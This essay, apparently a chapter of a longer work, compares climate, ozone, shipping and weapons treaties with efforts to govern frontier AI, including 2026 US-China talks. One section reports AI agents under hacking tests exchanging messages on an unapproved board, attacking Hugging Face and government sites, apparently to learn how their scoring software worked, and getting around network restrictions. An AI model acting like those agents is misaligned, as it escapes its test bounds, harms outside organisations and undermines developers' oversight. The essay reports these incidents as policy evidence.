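The usual explanation for weak climate policy is free-riding, in which each country leaves the cuts to others, as Olson expected of large groups. In an invented example, ten similar countries share the damage from warming equally. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country 50 dollars and prevents 200 dollars of damage worldwide, but only 20 dollars of that at home, so no country will make the cut alone. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays 50 dollars and avoids 200 dollars of damage, but each would do better still by leaving the cuts to the other nine, as in a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

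Some of what governments do fits this explanation. Before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the European Union offered to raise its 2020 target for cutting emissions from 20 per cent to 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. Their efforts didn't satisfy the EU, which kept its target at 20 per cent. Countries' voluntary pledges also add up to much less than they say they want. *International Climate Policy and the Collective Action Problem*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, notes that temperatures would still rise by more than two degrees if every country met its goal under the 2015 Paris Agreement.

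Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger disputed the free-riding account in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that climate policy depends mainly on distributive conflict, meaning conflict within each country between those who would gain from the policy and those who would pay for it. If free-riding were the problem, they reasoned, governments would match one another's efforts and do little until a treaty restrained free-riders. They found that the record supports neither prediction. Finland, Sweden and Norway, for example, were taxing carbon by 1991, before the UN climate convention existed.

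Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action predict neither of those things, so the tests are not evidence against the models. In the ten-country example, each country would make any cut that cost less than 20 dollars a tonne even without a treaty. It would have no reason to match the others' cuts, because its own share of the benefit is 20 dollars a tonne whatever they do. The Nordic taxes are therefore compatible with free-riding, as long as the countries would have done more under an enforceable deal. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *Reply*, maintained that empirical evidence for free-riding was consistently lacking.

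A better test is whether countries do less when others do more, as many free-riding models assume. Melnick (2025) found the opposite in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, which compared climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024, and the strictness of environmental policy in a smaller group. When other countries' average score on the OECD's 0-to-6 strictness index rose by one point, a country's own score was about 0.9 points higher the following year. Melnick attributes this to governments learning from each other that green investment can pay.

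He says these are correlations and don't prove cause. His calculations allow for a steady trend in each country, but a sudden change that affected every country, such as a sharp fall in the price of solar panels, could produce the same pattern. The results fit poorly with the simplest account of free-riding, but they don't show that countries do as much as they would under a binding deal.

American policy supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument more strongly. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, while other countries' policies changed far too little to explain the reversals. Similarly, Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after an election.

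The two accounts can be combined. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, points out that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby against the policy. Governments that give in to the lobbying then fail to cooperate with each other. On this view, domestic conflict largely determines what a state wants, and if it wants emissions cuts, free-riding limits what it can get from other states.

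Free-riding and distributive conflict have different remedies. The economist William Nordhaus proposed countering free-riding with a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on imports from non-members. A government can address distributive conflict without waiting for other countries, by compensating coal workers and subsidising new industries that will later lobby for climate policy. Promises to other countries also work differently from what free-riding theory suggests. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports experiments across ten major emitters in which a foreign government's pledge raised public support for ambitious policy only if it was unconditional. Pledges to act only if others did, the kind Europe offered in 2009, had no effect on public opinion abroad.

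### How the United States refused Kyoto and left Paris

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding emissions cuts, the US Senate passed a resolution by 95 votes to 0. It stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that required new cuts from rich countries unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Both explanations of climate policy fit this resolution. The condition about developing countries concerned free-riding, and China was the obvious target. The condition about economic harm protected American industries, and one of the resolution's two main sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented the coal state of West Virginia.

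The Kyoto Protocol required cuts only from industrialised countries. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it needed 67 votes, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only once industrialised countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, so after its refusal the treaty could not reach the threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17 per cent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. That offer gave Russia an interest in ratifying, but the Europeans had nothing comparable to offer Washington.

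Negotiators designed the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. Each country must submit a plan for its emissions, but it chooses the target itself and faces no penalty for missing it. On the last day in Paris, the American delegation noticed that one article said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, which might have required a Senate vote. It insisted on "should", which allowed President Barack Obama to join on his own authority.

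His successor, Donald Trump, could leave the same way. He announced a withdrawal in 2017 that took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it within weeks of taking office. Trump began a second withdrawal on his first day back in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the United States to leave the underlying UN climate convention of 1992, which the Senate had approved. No other country left the Paris Agreement during Trump's first term, so one major power's refusal did not bring it down, but staying in was also easy because the agreement requires so little.

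### Consensus at the climate summits

The convention's members decide by consensus because they have never agreed on how to vote. Their draft rules of procedure provided for majority decisions, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected in the 1990s, and the members have left out the voting rule ever since. Introducing a voting rule now would take consensus.

At the 2023 summit in Dubai, governments called for a transition away from fossil fuels, the first such call in a summit text. Two years later in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries wanted to go further. Bardsley (2025), in *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment*, reported that some oil producers strongly opposed this, and the final text contained no plan to phase out fossil fuels. Brazil instead announced separate road maps on fossil fuels and deforestation, with just under half of the countries taking part.

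The next summit, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. The last draft acknowledged that warming was projected to exceed 1.5 degrees but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia had opposed naming them. Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the European Union, Britain, Norway, Panama and several island states then rejected the text, and that no climate summit had failed in this way since Copenhagen. The United States was absent for the second year running, so the talks deadlocked without an American objection.

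The governments that raised the last objections in Antalya wanted stronger action. Under a consensus rule, the Marshall Islands can block a text as easily as Saudi Arabia can, but it gains much less by doing so, because without an agreement Saudi Arabia keeps selling oil while the sea around the Marshall Islands continues to rise.

Participants disagree about who was at fault. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the European Union then objected to provisions on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The presidency had its own compromise to defend. The Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi complained that rich countries had resisted discussing finance, and said that Saudi Arabia and Russia had blocked a separate decision on cutting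 emissions (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026). Poorer countries had good reason to be angry about money, because new pledges to the UN's Adaptation Fund came to about 50 million dollars, against a target of at least 1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

The failure in Antalya probably had little effect on emissions, because the proposed text was a political statement that would not have required any country to burn less coal. Governments settled 36 other agenda items. More than 90 countries also signed a voluntary pledge on electrification, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. Ana Toni, former chief executive of the Brazilian summit, said that governments had already agreed on much of what they must do and that "implementing it does not require consensus".

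### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, prefers consensus but can take binding decisions by vote. Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, 63 member states supported a plan that would gradually tighten limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships for any excess. It would have set the first global carbon price for any industry. Delegates met in London that October to adopt the plan, a step most observers had expected to be a formality, according to Newsmax's *Nations Preserve a Plan to Adopt a Global Fee on Shipping Emissions* (2026).

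The United States tried to stop them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the US threatened tariffs and port charges before the vote, and that Trump attacked the plan the day before as a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". The US also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions, according to Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026). On 17 October, delegates voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year.

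The United States could not have defeated this plan just by staying out of it. Countries that apply the IMO's pollution rules enforce them in their ports on ships from any country, and few of the world's ships sail under the American flag. Washington therefore lacked a capability veto over shipping and instead tried to change other governments' votes with threats that only a large economy can make.

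The IMO's rules also gave the opponents some help, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a measure by objecting in writing. Liberia, which has one of the largest registries, was among the opponents, and supporters feared a win too narrow to last. There were reasons for hesitation besides American pressure. Mishra (2025), in *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved*, reported opponents' argument that the plan could raise shipping costs by more than 10 per cent. Greece, Cyprus and Malta had threatened to break with the European position.

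In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to end work on the plan, and eight oil-producing states argued that it lacked the necessary consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The plan survived the spring session. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that by September, observers estimated that at least two-thirds of states supported a central system of charges and rewards. But on 4 December the IMO postponed adoption again, until October 2027. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* attributes the postponements to pressure from the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia, and says that governments may now consider a weaker version. Tuvalu's transport minister threatened to take the matter to international courts.

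Governments in London could thus decide by majority vote, the obvious cure for deadlock at the climate summits, but they still did not produce a rule. Because the United States could not block the rule with a single objection, it had to win over or frighten several dozen governments, which took more effort but succeeded.

### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

The United States, the leading power, supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every UN member has since joined, and production of CFCs has almost ended.

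The United States stood to gain from controlling ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that controls would cost the country 21 billion dollars. The benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be about 1.4 trillion dollars if it acted alone and 3.6 trillion under the Montreal Protocol. This met Olson's condition for a privileged group. For Kyoto, Sunstein cites an estimate that the United States would have paid 325 billion dollars for benefits of 12 billion. Later research puts the harm from warming higher, but in 1997 few American officials thought Kyoto would pay for itself.

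Substitutes also helped. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed strict controls until 1986, then supported an international agreement, partly because rules that applied to everyone would create a market for the replacements it was developing. The industry had few producers, and some of those likely to lose CFC sales could profit from substitutes, whereas coal companies had no comparable product to sell.

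The protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. From 1990 a fund financed by rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch to alternatives, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds all of them, though they have normally agreed by consensus.

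Public concern contributed early. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays in the mid-1970s after scientists warned about CFCs, and the government banned most such sprays in 1978. Ronald Reagan's administration was later divided over the treaty, and Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people rely on hats and sunglasses. Estimates of the costs and benefits strengthened the supporters' case. Awareness therefore changed US policy by showing the government that the rule already served its interests.

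### How solar power and batteries changed interests

Falling prices brought the largest recent change in climate politics. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. The research firm BloombergNEF found a similar fall in the price of battery packs. Governments that once had to ask voters to pay more for clean power can now often offer them cheaper power, and countries that import oil can spend less abroad.

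Political will helped bring prices down without a treaty. From 2000, a German law guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for 20 years, which consumers paid through their bills. Buyers in Germany and a few other countries created enough demand for Chinese manufacturers to build big factories, with generous support from Chinese authorities, and costs fell as production grew. China now makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels, and nearly half the new cars sold there in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids. China, which the US Senate once feared would free-ride, has a strong commercial interest in other countries' climate policies.

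This is the best evidence so far against premise 5, the claim that more concern elsewhere does not change the holders' interest. Germany produces about 2 per cent of the world's emissions and could not have forced China or the United States to act. But its voters and politicians helped make a substitute cheap, which changed what other governments wanted.

Cheap solar power doesn't gain everyone's support, however. It threatens the income of oil exporters, who may fight harder at the summits. In July 2025 the US Congress cut short tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars that it had passed only three years before, although many of the new factories were in Republican districts. Vasilopoulos reports that the United Nations Environment Programme still expects 2.8 degrees of warming this century.

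### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Climate harm accumulates from many sources, so a country that cuts its emissions reduces the danger a little, whatever others do. A coalition without the United States can still achieve something, and the Paris Agreement has survived two American withdrawals. If Germany and Brazil banned training frontier AI, they would barely affect the risk from systems built in California or Beijing. But a limit on frontier AI needs the consent of far fewer governments than a limit on global emissions does.

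No country gains by emitting its carbon before its rivals do. A country that burns coal while its neighbours stop may get cheaper energy, but not the power to dominate them. Governments are more tempted to refuse limits on AI if they believe the first to build very advanced systems will have a lasting military advantage. Many climate disputes are about who pays, and money can often settle them, just as rich countries paid for poorer ones to give up CFCs to protect the ozone layer. A fund could compensate a government for lost AI revenue much more easily than for letting a rival build advanced AI first.

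Substitutes are also harder to find for AI than for coal. Solar panels do the same job as a coal plant without the pollution, so making them cheaper weakens the case for coal. Safer AI systems might similarly satisfy a hospital or a bank, and governments could subsidise them without a treaty. But a military that wants the most powerful system available has less use for one made safer by limiting what it can do.

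## Frontier AI: the United Nations and the talks between the United States and China

According to premise 4, the powers refuse limits on AI out of self-interest, not ignorance. Events in 2026 tested this more directly than any poll could. AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers during tests by their developers. The heads of leading companies called for a slower pace, and two of them took their warning to the UN Security Council. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, these events should have made the United States and China noticeably more willing to accept limits.

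### What the developers learned in 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI began a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing how well these agents could hack. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored them worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

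Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had similarly breached three organisations since April during misconfigured tests. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, and other laboratories then reported incidents of their own.

The companies partly acted on this. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September after another agent got around its network restrictions. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

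On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for a slower pace. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the risks. Two months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

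These warnings are partly self-interested, since a coordinated slowdown would make it harder for newcomers to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But shelving a product costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than publishing an essay. Amodei's proposals also look like a sensible move in an assurance game, because he offered to take the steps that were safe to take alone and asked others to join in the rest. A company that slowed down by itself would mostly lose customers to its rivals.

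### What the UN can decide about civilian AI

Altman and Amodei's briefing committed the Security Council to nothing, and the United States could veto any resolution that followed.

The UN's new AI bodies are much weaker than the Council. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and each year they summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel could report that agents are likely to escape from tests again, but it could not require OpenAI to hand over its records or order anyone to stop testing.

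The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the meeting can't adopt a treaty or bind anyone. Neither body deals with military AI.

The United States used to lead on AI in the Assembly. In March 2024, under Biden, it sponsored the first Assembly resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. Under Trump it has turned against the UN's role. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay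 against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel was created despite American opposition, but it can't restrict American laboratories, so a wish to protect the American lead doesn't explain the opposition well. As with the 2025 resolution on military AI, a general dislike of UN rule-making explains the vote better, perhaps along with fear that a weak body will grow stronger. Trump has been friendlier to international rules on dangers that come from other countries. In his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, he proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

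China has taken the opposite position in public. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. At the World AI Conference there in July 2026, Xi Jinping warned against "new historical injustices" in the age of AI (Ma, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, 2026). He also called for shared rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). This position also serves China's interests, because common rules could slow the leading country and many poorer countries like to hear a great power say that AI should not belong to a few. China has not said which limits it would accept on its own most capable systems.

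The UN track mostly produces awareness, which is not lacking, according to premise 4. It could still help later, because negotiators who accept the same facts have less to argue about. The ozone talks of the 1980s, for example, benefited from an international scientific assessment.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China have agreed on a little more with each other. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was easy to accept because neither government had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. It also included no inspections, which would have required access to each country's most secret systems.

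Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. During the September visit, Xi asked for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. But they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on a dialogue that would let the two sides warn each other of AI threats, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. When the leaders met in Shenzhen almost two months later, their officials had still not settled how the channel would work,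 according to Veja.

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology "under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

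The next day, back in Washington, Bessent announced an apparent advance. He told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. When NBC asked what guardrails on "a minimal basis" would mean, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Greek edition of HuffPost, citing Reuters.

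The Chinese accounts do not confirm the military agreement. The fullest one, from Xinhua's Korean service, includes Xi's words about human control, Trump's call for closer cooperation on super intelligence, farm goods and energy, and a plan by the two sides to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. It does not mention military AI. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

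| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence", September 2026 | Agreed | China "attaches importance" to Trump's term |
| Humans in military AI decisions, November 2026 | Agreed, says Bessent | Only Xi's general remark about human control |
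| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | Agreed, says Trump | Only a call by Trump for cooperation |

The dispute over the name, reported in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), is trivial, but it shows that the White House had already described a polite Chinese reply as an agreement that autumn. That is a reason to be careful with Bessent's claim. He may still be right, since China has stayed silent without denying it, and leaders sometimes agree in private on things that one side prefers not to publish.

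### What the military understanding would forbid

Bessent described the understanding in three ways that differ in strictness. Requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but a ban on autonomy in "major military actions" probably would not. Later in the same interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under that version, a general could order an attack and leave the choice of every target to machines.

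The narrowest version would change almost nothing, since no army is known to want AI to start major operations on its own. The broadest would go well beyond what American diplomats accepted in Geneva, where they had reportedly helped remove the human check on targets identified by AI. If the president had really accepted such a check in Shenzhen, his delegation could have proposed restoring it that same week, before the conference agreed only to more talks.

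American defence policy also points towards the narrow version. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces, but neither has passed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. That aim gives it a reason to keep human involvement brief.

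### How the danger became an argument for speed

Trump is aware that AI can be dangerous. In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", VOA reported, and the next day he joked that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". A report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by KJZZ, described the joint guardrails he announced as a new step for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. He announced them while facing criticism over technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His awareness of the danger may therefore have moved him somewhat, but the promise he made has no content yet.

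He also told Fox News, according to Frudd, that he would accept "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November he said "whoever wins SI wins", and a leader who thinks this has heard the warnings and decided that winning matters more.

Bessent's comments show how a warning about AI can strengthen the case for racing to build it. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But American models carried out the best-documented attacks of the summer, including the one on Hugging Face. Those attacks are a reason to slow American developers down, and blaming China obscures this. His response is close to Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that officials who learned how powerful AI was would become more afraid of falling behind.

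Beliefs about the size of the American lead also matter because, in the worked example of a race between unequal powers, a leader that expects its rival to stay behind has little reason to negotiate. Trump said the United States was "leading in AI by a lot", and Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. They may be right about chips, but Chinese models have been closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. General Groves was mistaken in 1946 when he expressed the same confidence in the American lead in nuclear weapons.

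Premise 4 is therefore only partly right. The American government's refusal in 2026 did not come from a lack of warnings. But its view of its interest depends on judgements about who causes the danger and how quickly China can catch up, and at least one of them conflicts with the public record.

### Shared risks, cheap talk or a first step

The record of 2026 supports three interpretations. Bessent offered one when he called the AI race and the military understanding "two very different" matters. On this view, the powers act on risks they share but refuse any limit on their lead. The incident channel fits this view, because an AI attack that each side mistook for the other's could start a crisis neither wants. So does the new export rule of 16 November, which restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce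 ministries both objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union behaved similarly in 1963, when they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow but kept building missiles.

An Associated Press report in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) says that Trump held off on tougher chip restrictions to avoid insulting China. This is consistent with the new rule if he rejected something stricter. That would mean the competition has limits when the two leaders are about to meet.

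A more sceptical interpretation is that the statements are cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. The military understanding fits this well, since it has no text, definitions or monitoring, and one of the two parties has not mentioned it. Trump also had reasons to announce something, since his party had just lost an election in which data centres were an issue and the trip had produced few other results.

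Cheap talk is a particular problem in an assurance game, as the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. In the earlier example with a perceived harm of 10, a power that intends to build gets −5 if its rival holds back and −10 if its rival builds too. It therefore gains by persuading the rival to hold back, just as an honest power does. Both would make the same promise, so the rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of power it faces. It can tell only from an action that a power planning to build would lose too much by taking.

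The most hopeful interpretation is that the leaders have begun such a process but have not reached the stage where they must give something up. The test ban of 1963 started partly this way. In a speech the month before the treaty, Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Trump and Xi have met often, they have officials working on AI, and both now say in public that they want safeguards. Frudd quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". But neither has made an offer comparable to Kennedy's, which the Soviet Union could check with its own instruments.

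Later events should help to separate these interpretations.

| What to watch | Only shared risks | Cheap talk | Start of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident channel after an AI attack | Both sides use it, mainly about attacks by others | Officials don't call, or don't answer | Each side also reports failures of its own systems |
| Human control of military AI | A joint text on nuclear weapons and accidental war | No joint text | A joint text, then published orders to each side's forces |
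| Training of the most capable systems | No limits | No limits | Advance notice, then some way to check it |

Governments may not use a channel even when they have one. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident would make the channel harder to use, because the government at fault might have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system. A warning could also come after the damage, when it would be of limited use. Even OpenAI needed days to work out what had happened at Hugging Face.

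For now, the shared-risk interpretation best fits the incident channel, and the cheap-talk interpretation best fits the military understanding. The case for an assurance process rests mostly on the leaders' tone and the number of their meetings. A published text on military AI would strengthen that case a little, but prior notice of the largest training runs would strengthen it much more, because it would give the other side information about the race itself.

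### What smaller states lose when two powers set the terms

Trump rejected global regulation on 19 November and announced guardrails with Xi on 20 November. The two statements are consistent if he objects less to rules than to letting other countries write them. Smaller states would still gain from a deal between the United States and China that made an AI disaster less likely, without giving anything up. Two governments can also settle issues that 193 would argue about for years.

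They would lose influence over which dangers get attention. The United States and China worry about cyberattacks, losing control of AI and accidental war. A government that worries about biased software in its welfare system or the loss of its call-centre jobs has nobody in those talks to raise its concerns. It may also not hear about the dangers the two powers discuss. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, but the incident channel connects only the United States and China, so Australia would depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

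A spoken understanding makes this worse, because other governments cannot quote it, join it or complain when someone breaks it. The Associated Press reported that the meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen had already unnerved smaller countries, which feared the three wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence and decide matters such as Ukraine without the people concerned.

The two powers may also come to bargain over access to the technology. The November chip rule increased scrutiny of exports to several countries besides China, Mint reported. Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. If he carries this out, countries that expected to host American computing power will have to rent it remotely, on terms that a president can change.

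The G20 summit of large economies in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026 is the next opportunity to see what Trump and Xi meant. enikos.gr's *G20*, citing the Associated Press, reported on 4 December that the two were expected to meet there again. The G20 includes countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia alongside the powers. But according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, American officials had cut back its agenda by July and were presenting the summit as a backdrop for the Trump-Xi meeting. In November 2025, Trump had said he would not invite South Africa, a full member that had hosted the previous summit.

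## What states without a veto can do

States left out of the Trump–Xi talks can write their own rules, make the consequences of refusal worse, make compliance easier to check, or prepare for a crisis that changes the powers' minds. Writing rules without the powers tests premise 2, that rules reduce the risk only if they bind the holders. The other routes test premise 5, that more concern elsewhere does not change the holders' interest.

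### How two treaties left a consensus forum

Campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons without the military powers usually cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In both cases, governments first tried to negotiate through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), then negotiated elsewhere when its consensus rule stopped them.

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after a war has ended. In May 1996, the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on these mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning them. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and a delay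 of several years, but withdrew its proposals when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until someone touches them. In November 2006 the CCW's parties declined to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty banning the weapons at a conference in Dublin. Three years later the United States, Russia and China supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have let them keep their newer cluster munitions. About 50 states objected, most of them supporters of the ban. Because the CCW decides by consensus, they were able to block the protocol and protect the treaty.

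Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and all the cluster munitions they had declared, about 1.5 million. The effect on non-members is harder to establish. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and the campaign's yearly report, *Landmine Monitor*, now lists about a dozen that still make them or reserve the right to. Legal exports nearly stopped, though the United States had ended its own in 1992, five years before the treaty. The last American maker of cluster munitions, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would end production, citing weak orders and the political climate.

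Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the mine ban changed the standard people applied even to states that rejected it, and sometimes changed what those states did. In 2014, for example, President Barack Obama's administration promised not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, although no treaty required this. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 a year around 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, before new wars raised them again. Part of that fall came from clearing old minefields, which the ban's members could do without Russia or the United States. Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a general claim about weapons.

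### When members feel threatened

The record since 2022 is much worse. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the mine ban, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

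The United States repeatedly changed its policy on mines. Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022. But Biden then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it antipersonnel mines in 2024. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's limits.

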